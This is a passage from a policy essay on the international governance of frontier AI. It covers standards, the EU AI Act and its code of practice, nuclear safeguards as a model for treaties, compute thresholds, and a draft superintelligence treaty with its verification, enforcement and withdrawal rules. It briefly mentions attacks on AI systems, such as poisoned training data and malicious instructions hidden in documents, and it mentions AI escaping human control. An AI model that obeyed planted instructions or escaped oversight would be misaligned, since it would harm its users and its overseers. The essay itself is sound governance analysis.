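ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. An outside auditor can then certify it, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. But the organisation largely decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that gives real help with biological weapons, and another records the same risk and releases the model anyway. Both might keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures.

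The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, and rejected the standard for this purpose, finding "foundational differences" between the two in their aims and their concept of risk. Roughly, the ISO standard helps an organisation manage uncertainty about its own objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. The British standards body, BSI (2026), also found that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the strategy for complying with the Act that Article 17 requires.

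A trading partner might cite the sardines case to challenge Europe's EN 18286 at the WTO, because an international standard already existed. The Commission's finding that the international standard has a different aim from the Act would be a good defence. Such a standard is plausibly an ineffective way to achieve the Act's aim, and the complaining country would have to prove otherwise. The agreement might not apply, because it covers only goods. It could apply to AI inside a medical device, but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO rules on standards for services are weaker.

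ETSI's baseline developed from a British government code of practice. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and address attacks such as poisoning the training data or hiding malicious instructions in a document the system reads. Developers must protect confidential model weights proportionately. The baseline is useful advice for a bank or a software company, but it doesn't specify whether the defences have to stop an ordinary criminal or a foreign intelligence service, so two inspectors could disagree about whether a frontier developer's protection was proportionate.

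No standard from these bodies limits dangerous capabilities, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models. Scientists still disagree about how to measure such capabilities. Making a standard public could also help someone trying to build a biological weapon, if it included detailed tests of whether a model can assist with that.

### The code that stands in for a standard

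The AI Act places duties on the companies behind the most advanced models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these companies must guard against harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and limit their models' risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

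A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, serves in place of a standard. A company that signs it writes a safety and security framework, decides which levels of risk it will accept, and tests its models against them. The company also names the attackers its security should withstand, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

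Parts of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice still need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who within a company is responsible for severe risks. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report offers a checklist for doing so. An inspector could use it to check whether a company had assigned these responsibilities, but not whether the resulting risk was low enough.

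The code is stronger than a private pledge because the AI Office can question a company's choices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies are American, but Europe has authority over them because they do business there.

### Whether EU rules spread through the market

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how the EU can regulate companies worldwide without persuading any other government. She gives five conditions:

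- The EU's market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than other places do.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for Europe.

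If all five conditions hold, companies apply the European rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Because they have already paid to comply, they may also want their own governments to impose the rule on competitors. When foreign legislatures copy EU law, for this or any other reason, the effect becomes de jure.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected at least parts of the law to produce both effects. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American technology companies with high-risk products, partly because changing a system early in its development can be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

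OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer normally trains a model once and tests it before selling it anywhere, so those tests also benefit people outside Europe. Meta refused to sign. In 2024 it had said it would withhold a model that handled both images and text from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, and its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, denied people and companies based there rights to the model.

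Bradford's last condition therefore holds for some duties and fails for others. Protecting the European copy of a model's weights achieves little if an identical copy in Texas is unguarded, so a company has to secure both. But it can easily switch off a feature for European users or delay a European launch by six months. Control over market access also gives the EU little leverage over models that a company never sells there, and the AI Act excludes military and national security uses.

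The third condition has weakened too. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before most companies had to comply with them, so there has been little evidence of whether those rules would spread.

Other legislatures have a mixed record. In December 2024, South Korea passed a law with special duties for "high-impact" AI, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill based on levels of risk. Vietnam adopted a risk-based law a year later. However, Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, Japan chose a law without penalties, and Colorado passed an act on high-risk AI in 2024 but then postponed it.

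Okolo and Raji find similar variety in Africa. One Nigerian bill provides for risk assessment but doesn't define risk levels as the EU does, and a Kenyan bill would create a professional society and license the technology. Critics they cite doubt that European rules suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce the law.

The idea of classifying AI by risk has clearly spread, although legislators may have taken it from several sources. The duties that matter most for frontier AI have spread much less. In the study of twenty middle powers, only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

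### Trade law's exception for security

Governments can also set aside trade rules for national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a WTO member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to supplying armed forces or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade separately recognises national security as a legitimate aim of product rules.

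For decades it was unclear whether a tribunal could review a government's claim that its security justified a trade restriction. In 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, a WTO panel decided that it could. The panel checked for itself whether there was an emergency and whether the measures were at least plausibly connected to the security interest, and found that Russia met both conditions. In December 2022 other panels ruled that the United States had failed to show an emergency that justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed. It had blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and none had been left since 2020, so the appeal in practice suspended the rulings.

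The exception could help supporters of an AI standard. WTO rules generally forbid export bans, so members of an agreement who refused to sell chips to outsiders would probably need to rely on it. They would have a reasonable case for chips that could end up in military systems. China complained to the WTO about American chip restrictions in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security.

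A government can use the same argument to keep out foreign AI that meets every international standard. An American regulator could refuse a certified Chinese model because the model might send data to Beijing, and a Chinese regulator could refuse an American one for similar reasons. A developer that paid for the tests and the certificate still could not be sure of being allowed to sell in the other country.

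## What a treaty on the most capable AI would have to specify and verify

A government that distrusts a foreign certificate might still accept the findings of inspectors it helped choose, but those inspectors would need agreed rules to check against. A security treaty on frontier AI would have to specify what it regulates, the threshold at which its rules apply, which safeguards it requires, who checks them, what happens after a breach and how a party can withdraw. Nuclear law is the most complete precedent. States have admitted foreign nuclear inspectors for more than sixty years, but Iraq and North Korea evaded them in ways that an AI treaty would have to anticipate.

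### From regional nuclear inspections to worldwide ones

Two regional systems are older than the worldwide Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1957 six West European states founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and gave it inspectors who check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material. In 1967 the Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, and they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 190 states are parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that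 it was leaving.

Both regional treaties remained regional and continued alongside the universal one. Euratom's members made a joint agreement with the IAEA in 1973, and inspectors from both now visit the same plants. Their safeguards are essentially the same, according to the reference article *Weapon-Grade Plutonium and Uranium, Tracking*. The Treaty of Tlatelolco relied on IAEA inspections from the start. Argentina and Brazil, rivals that had stayed out of the NPT, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, let the IAEA inspect them too, and had both joined the NPT by 1998. On this precedent, a European AI inspectorate could do the routine inspections in its own region under a worldwide treaty, provided that outsiders could check its results.

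### What nuclear inspectors look for

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so they look for the loss of a "significant quantity". The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines this as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in the process. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect that a significant quantity is missing within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

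An advisory group proposed these detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Critics have long argued that a competent weapon designer needs much less material. Even so, having a rough number let inspectors start work, and nearly fifty years later they still use it to decide how often to visit a plant.

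The routine resembles a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear sites and material and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. One reason for the cameras is that measurement error limits what the accounts can show. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen anything.

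Iraq evaded the system by leaving things out of its declaration. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found the material there accounted for. After the war they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a complex they had been visiting. Their agreement with Iraq gave them routine access only to the declared parts.

In North Korea, inspectors did find evidence that the government's declaration was wrong. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples pointed to several. Intelligence from member states also indicated undeclared waste sites. When the agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that notice in June 1993, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions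 over the programme until 2006.

The IAEA responded to these cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including research and equipment manufacture, and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice. The protocol can work, as it did in 2019 and 2020, when the IAEA used this kind of access to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran.

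The additional protocol is also optional. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 144 had an additional protocol, by the IAEA's count. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 non-nuclear-armed states that had only the older agreement at the end of 2024, and four that had neither. States with very little nuclear material could also sign a different protocol that suspended most inspections. In 2005 the agency's board decided that the original version of that protocol was a weakness in the system, but 15 states still had it in 2024, according to the IAEA. Negotiators of an AI treaty might be tempted to excuse countries without large data centres in the same way. Such a country could then import chips for years before anyone had the right to inspect it.

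### Where chips resemble uranium

Nuclear safeguards concentrate on fissile material because producing it is the hard part of building a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that enrichment is the main barrier to obtaining weapons uranium. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent is computing power, because training depends on chips with very few suppliers. Besides the Dutch and Taiwanese bottlenecks, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the fast memory that AI chips need, which only three companies make. A treaty body could therefore register new chips at a handful of factories and track them to the data centres.

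Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that computing is easier to regulate than data or software because it requires visible buildings and a lot of power, suppliers can withhold it, and it can be measured. The usual measure is the total number of computing operations in a training run. A threshold on that total serves the same purpose as the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, since it separates what inspectors must catch from what they can ignore.

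AI differs from nuclear material in ways that matter for verification. Reactor fuel usually contains 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons material typically about 90 percent, so a government has to enrich the fuel further to make a weapon, and that work is detectable. But chips used to run a model for customers can be used for a forbidden training run the next day. Nuclear accounting also reveals theft because the stolen material is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have to test a company's defences directly.

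The NPT is also a poor model for deciding which states to inspect. Its five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only at selected facilities under voluntary arrangements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI treaty with the same design would send inspectors to countries without frontier models and largely exempt the American and Chinese laboratories. Soviet-American arms control is a better guide, because the 1991 START treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites.

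### How better algorithms break the comparison

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be worth the same to a bomb-maker in 2040 as it was in 1977. The computing needed for a dangerous AI model keeps falling, because researchers find more efficient ways to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If a capability needs $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it needs

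$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

If the computing needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years (since $3^{4.2}$ is about 100). By then, a treaty with a fixed threshold would allow anyone to build the models it was written to prevent without telling an inspector. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate cited in the draft, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

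Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari notes that the computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months while the EU's threshold has stayed at $10^{25}$ operations, and cites a recommendation to raise it to $10^{26}$. Either raising or lowering the threshold can make sense, depending on the aim. Supervising only the leading developers requires raising it repeatedly, while keeping a particular capability out of reach requires lowering it repeatedly. Negotiators would have to choose one aim, then give some body the power to change the threshold, as aviation and shipping treaties do for their technical rules. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency like the IAEA that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

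Each time the computing threshold is lowered, more companies, universities and countries come under inspection. A limit on computing alone would also allow progress to continue through data and algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how states could verify compliance with a ban on some kinds of research, which would be much more intrusive than any rule in the nuclear treaties.

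### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The fullest proposed text comes from Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Besides its rules on outsiders, the text limits what its own parties may do, and sorts training runs by size:

- Above $10^{24}$ operations, nobody may train a model. (For further training of models that already exist, the limit is $10^{23}$.)
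- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below $10^{22}$, developers need no permission.

These limits are so low that some models trained in 2025 already exceeded the highest one. The draft's commentary accepts this because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that set a ceiling, which ranged from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$, a thousandfold difference. This is a sign that the field does not yet have an equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold.

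The hardware rules follow from the training limits. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. One H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its rated speed, so 16 would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and about two years to reach $10^{24}$. A small company could own up to 16 H100s without reporting them, but could not do much forbidden training on them in a useful time.

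Parties would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared sites and hand over a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If someone produced credible evidence of a hidden site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Parties would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which the nuclear treaties do not require.

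The United States and China would oversee all this through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. The council would act by consensus and would have to approve any challenge inspection, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft only partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical staff collected and by barring each party from interfering with another's satellites or hiding things from those satellites. This is roughly how the superpowers policed their missile treaties, and it gives the other 190 or so states very little say.

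### Safeguards for the models that remain

The draft mainly limits how powerful models may become. A security standard would also need rules against the misuse and theft of the powerful models that developers are allowed to keep. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a rule. Before deploying a frontier model widely, a company would have to run specified tests of how much the model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and reduce the risk if the results are bad.

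Such rules come closer to what governments care about than computing thresholds do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that these thresholds are a stand-in. Ideally, states would approve a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but researchers don't yet know enough to say what a good one contains. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a rule might not achieve the policy's aim, because a model could pass the required test and still be dangerous in a way that the test did not measure.

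The treaty's scope matters as much as the tests. If parties could exempt national security activities, as they can under the AI Convention, a government could move a forbidden training run into a military programme and still comply.

### What inspectors could check now

Recent studies broadly agree on which methods are ready:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to known data centres | Whether the chips match the declaration | Available now |
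| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Available now, but weaker for smaller sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Devices attached to the chips' network and power supply | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
| Security features inside the chips | How much computing took place, and for what | Partly built, needs research and often new chips |

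Ansari rated twenty mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. For instance, meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so states that began in 2027 would have them between about 2032 and 2035. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 400 to 6,500 in that time.

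Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own, and find a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and only the methods that rely on people could start soon.

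Foreign inspectors also need access that doesn't let them copy a developer's code and weights, which rivals would like to steal. Researchers hope to solve this with equipment that both sides have examined and that reports only whether a rule was kept. Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as it shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors leave behind.

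Until then, a crude rule would be easier to verify than a subtle one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors cannot tell what the chips in a known facility are doing, the operators can switch the chips off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. Showing that running chips did only permitted work is much harder. Inspectors under a treaty signed in 2027 could therefore verify a shutdown fairly well, but if the treaty let companies keep using their chips for anything except dangerous training, inspectors would have to take much of the companies' compliance on trust.

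Hidden data centres, the equivalent of Iraq's secret programme, are the weakest point in verification. Large sites need so much cooling and electricity that satellites can usually find them. But as the computing needed to violate the treaty falls, a site big enough to do so becomes harder to tell from an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection of hidden sites to fail before control of known sites or new chips does. They cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have innocent owners, but nobody could yet draw up a complete register. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out law and politics, so they assume that states let inspectors use the methods that work.

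### What would follow a breach

When the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. After Iran faced both sanctions and military force, inspectors knew less about its nuclear program than before. In November 2025, the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board noted that earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were back in effect. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the agency's director general was still asking for access to the others and for an account of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the IAEA (2025).

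The Scher draft sets a faster process, in which an accused party must explain itself within five days and the Executive Council can then demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a party could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, against members and non-members. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers would not accept that a training run is an armed attack.

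None of this would work well against China and the United States, the two states that matter most. Each can veto a Security Council resolution and, under the draft, could block a finding against itself. If one broke the treaty, the other's real remedy would be to stop complying too. That threat may be enough if both governments fear an unrestrained race more than restraint and can detect a breach before the violator benefits from it.

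### How a party leaves

A treaty that says nothing about leaving does not normally allow it, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so most security treaties include an exit clause. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements to see how they end. The following are from his survey:

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan |
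| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1 year, after the first four | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first three | United States, twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the period in its Article X is three.)

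None of the treaties he surveyed includes a test for deciding when the danger is over, though they do provide for members that want to leave early. This matters little for a ban on biological weapons, which states intend to keep permanently. But most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary, and a government may hesitate to accept one if nobody can say what conditions would end it.

Finke suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. They would not have to define safety before the science exists, but an impatient government could easily get out by refusing every set of conditions and then refusing the extension.

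He also recommends that a party be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. In his example, the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training runs, and a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The parties should be free of the treaty before that state can overtake them. Since construction can take as little as four months, a longer notice period could leave them bound after that state starts training. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had a notice period longer than four months.

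The figure depends on several assumptions. The limit must be about as large as one American data centre's contribution to a current frontier run, and construction must not get faster. The parties must be unable to predict or prevent the outsider's growth. Good chip tracking would change that. Nobody can switch off another country's chips, so the main penalty for a violation is a damaged reputation. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

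His scenario treats the danger as coming from outside, but a member could also use the withdrawal clause to escape the limit, and a short notice period would make that easier. A state with large data centres could announce its departure and legally begin a forbidden training run four months later. To guard against this, the Scher draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

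This closes the gap only on paper, because a government that was leaving in order to race would have little reason to disarm first. North Korea accepted years of sanctions rather than give up its nuclear programme. The draft's commentary mentions a stronger measure, switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently disable each other's chips, but Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research. For now, how much warning the other parties get depends mostly on the length of the notice period, and four months is not much time to respond to a rival whose data centres are already running.

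### Whether to negotiate such a treaty now

One objection to a treaty is that too little is known about where the danger begins. A ceiling set without that knowledge may forbid useful models and still miss harmful ones, and a false sense of security could be worse than none. The draft's introduction acknowledges that the agreement would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. Critics can add that it would track researchers and put two governments in charge of everyone's most powerful computers. Baker and colleagues share the concern about concentrated power, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves.

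Denying chips to non-members may also harden the rivalry that a treaty is meant to calm. The World Internet Conference paper argues that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and leave less room for cooperation. (Its home is Beijing, the main target of those controls.)

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises two other critics who think governments would be wasting their time. The think tank Chatham House expects meaningful coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, because private companies hold the information about what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international bodies lack the power to enforce them. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argues that countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI.

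The case for acting early is that verification becomes harder with time. Once a dangerous model exists, controls on training are no longer enough, and inspectors also have to monitor how people run models. Each year adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. The Scher draft says that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in late 2025, but might once governments understood what was at stake. Chip manufacturing may also spread to more companies and countries, and a register is practical only while there are few factories to monitor.

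Even if Chatham House is right about the crisis, that is not a reason to wait. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and fairly quickly. Governments responding to a crisis use whatever is ready. If nobody has built and tested the verification equipment by then, governments will have to choose between a verifiable shutdown and promises they can't check.

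The objections are strong against a ban on training above $10^{24}$ operations and the use of force to uphold it, but much weaker against preparations such as a register of new chips, trial inspections by consenting states and research on monitoring devices. The Scher draft's staged version begins with transparency and confidence-building, well before any limit on training. These steps would be useful under almost any later rule, including one that only required companies to test their models and guard the weights. They would not commit any government to a training limit, but they would still require the United States and China to let outsiders count their chips.

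## The United States, China and the rival groups of states

Most of those chips are in two countries. The UN's scientific panel put about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15 percent in China, as Tanner and colleagues report. The rest of the world shares the last tenth. A treaty's coverage therefore looks very different when measured by computing power instead of by number of states:

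| Group | States | Share of UN members | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Convention without the United States | 46 | 24 percent | At most 10 percent |
| AI Convention with the United States | 47 | 24 percent | 75 to 85 percent |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed | 37 | 19 percent | 15 to 25 percent |
| The United States and China alone | 2 | 1 percent | 90 percent |

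(All the rows assume that every signatory ratifies. The first two include the 27 EU members, which the EU's ratification covers. The ranges allow for any division of the last tenth.)

American ratification alone would multiply the computing power covered by the AI Convention at least eightfold. This is a rough measure, because companies can rent computers abroad and machines outside the 500 largest also matter. A treaty can also cover a data centre without making it safer. The United States could ratify the convention, choose the looser option for private companies and cite a voluntary scheme as its way of complying.

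### Whether the United States could ratify

The Biden administration signed the AI Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty needs support from both.

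The Senate can reject even undemanding treaties. In December 2012 it voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of approval. American law had been a model for the convention, and the Obama administration had assured senators that joining would require no new legislation. But the Senate approved the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2006, so it does not reject the Council's treaties on principle. A signature also does not expire. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988.

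A president without enough Senate votes could try to accept the AI Convention as an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally without the Senate's approval. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, reasoning that existing law was enough to carry it out. A later administration might argue the same about the AI Convention, since it lets parties "maintain" existing measures. The argument would fail for a treaty that made private laboratories admit foreign inspectors, because Congress would almost certainly have to legislate for that. A president can also leave an executive agreement as easily as a predecessor joined it, as happened with the Paris Agreement.

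Donald Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so the United States is very unlikely to ratify a safety treaty before his term ends in January 2029.

### What Washington offers instead

The nearest American equivalent to a security rule for frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

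Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing. The only stated purpose of the 30 days is to identify covered models. The order gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies. The government's own AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

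Another government could not rely on this scheme as evidence that American models are secure, because the criteria are secret, a developer can decline to take part, and the framework specifies no finding that would keep a model off the market. The scheme does get officials and companies used to sharing models before release, which any stricter system would also need. The US government can also intervene without a licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, it made Anthropic suspend two models on national security grounds. But there is no published standard that would let a company or a foreign government predict when it will intervene.

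A presidential memorandum of 5 June on the government's own use of AI directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The administration will not accept such limits from a supplier, so it is unlikely to accept them from foreign inspectors.

The main American project abroad is Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure its members' supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more signatories, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

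Pax Silica is meant to protect supply chains, not to set a level of safety for models, but one of its projects could still help a future treaty. The State Department wants to fund a platform that verifies where chips and critical minerals come from and speeds up their shipment, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. An inspectorate that tracked chips from the factory to the data centre would need similar records. It would also have to follow the chips after delivery, which customs authorities have little reason to do.

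At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He accepted, however, that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. This position leaves more room for a deal between two governments than for a treaty among 190.

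### What China asks for, and the organisation it founded

At the same summit, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Few governments would object to human control in principle, but it is hard to define precisely enough for someone to notice when a developer has lost it.

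China's larger initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and the full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

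The 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India. UN figures for their populations add up to about 40 percent of the world's total, while SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, cites a Chinese estimate of nearly half. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and there was no sign by early December that it had them, although SESEC calls the 37 member states.

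The agreement's stated aim is to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras has gone through it article by article. Article 2 lists four purposes, one of which is to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

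- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
- helping countries build the capacity to use AI
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations.

According to Magliveras (2026), WAICO does not require its members to take any specific safety measure, such as testing models, reporting accidents or making companies guard their model weights. Its firmer obligations concern membership itself, such as paying annual contributions and giving a year's notice before leaving. The AI Convention does require its parties to have measures for assessing and reducing risks, though each party decides what those measures are.

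WAICO could still become a source of rules. Its Council of member states has to seek consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 37 members, 25 would make a quorum and 17 votes could be enough. Magliveras thinks the organisation might adopt binding principles without negotiating another treaty, though governments would first want to settle whether an outvoted member would have to follow them. An organisation that can vote could update a standard faster than one that needs unanimity, but the standard would do little about frontier models unless China wanted it, because China is the only member with a leading AI industry.

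Companies and individuals can also help fund the organisation if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. AI developers could therefore help pay for the body that coordinates the rules they work under.

### What supporters and critics make of it

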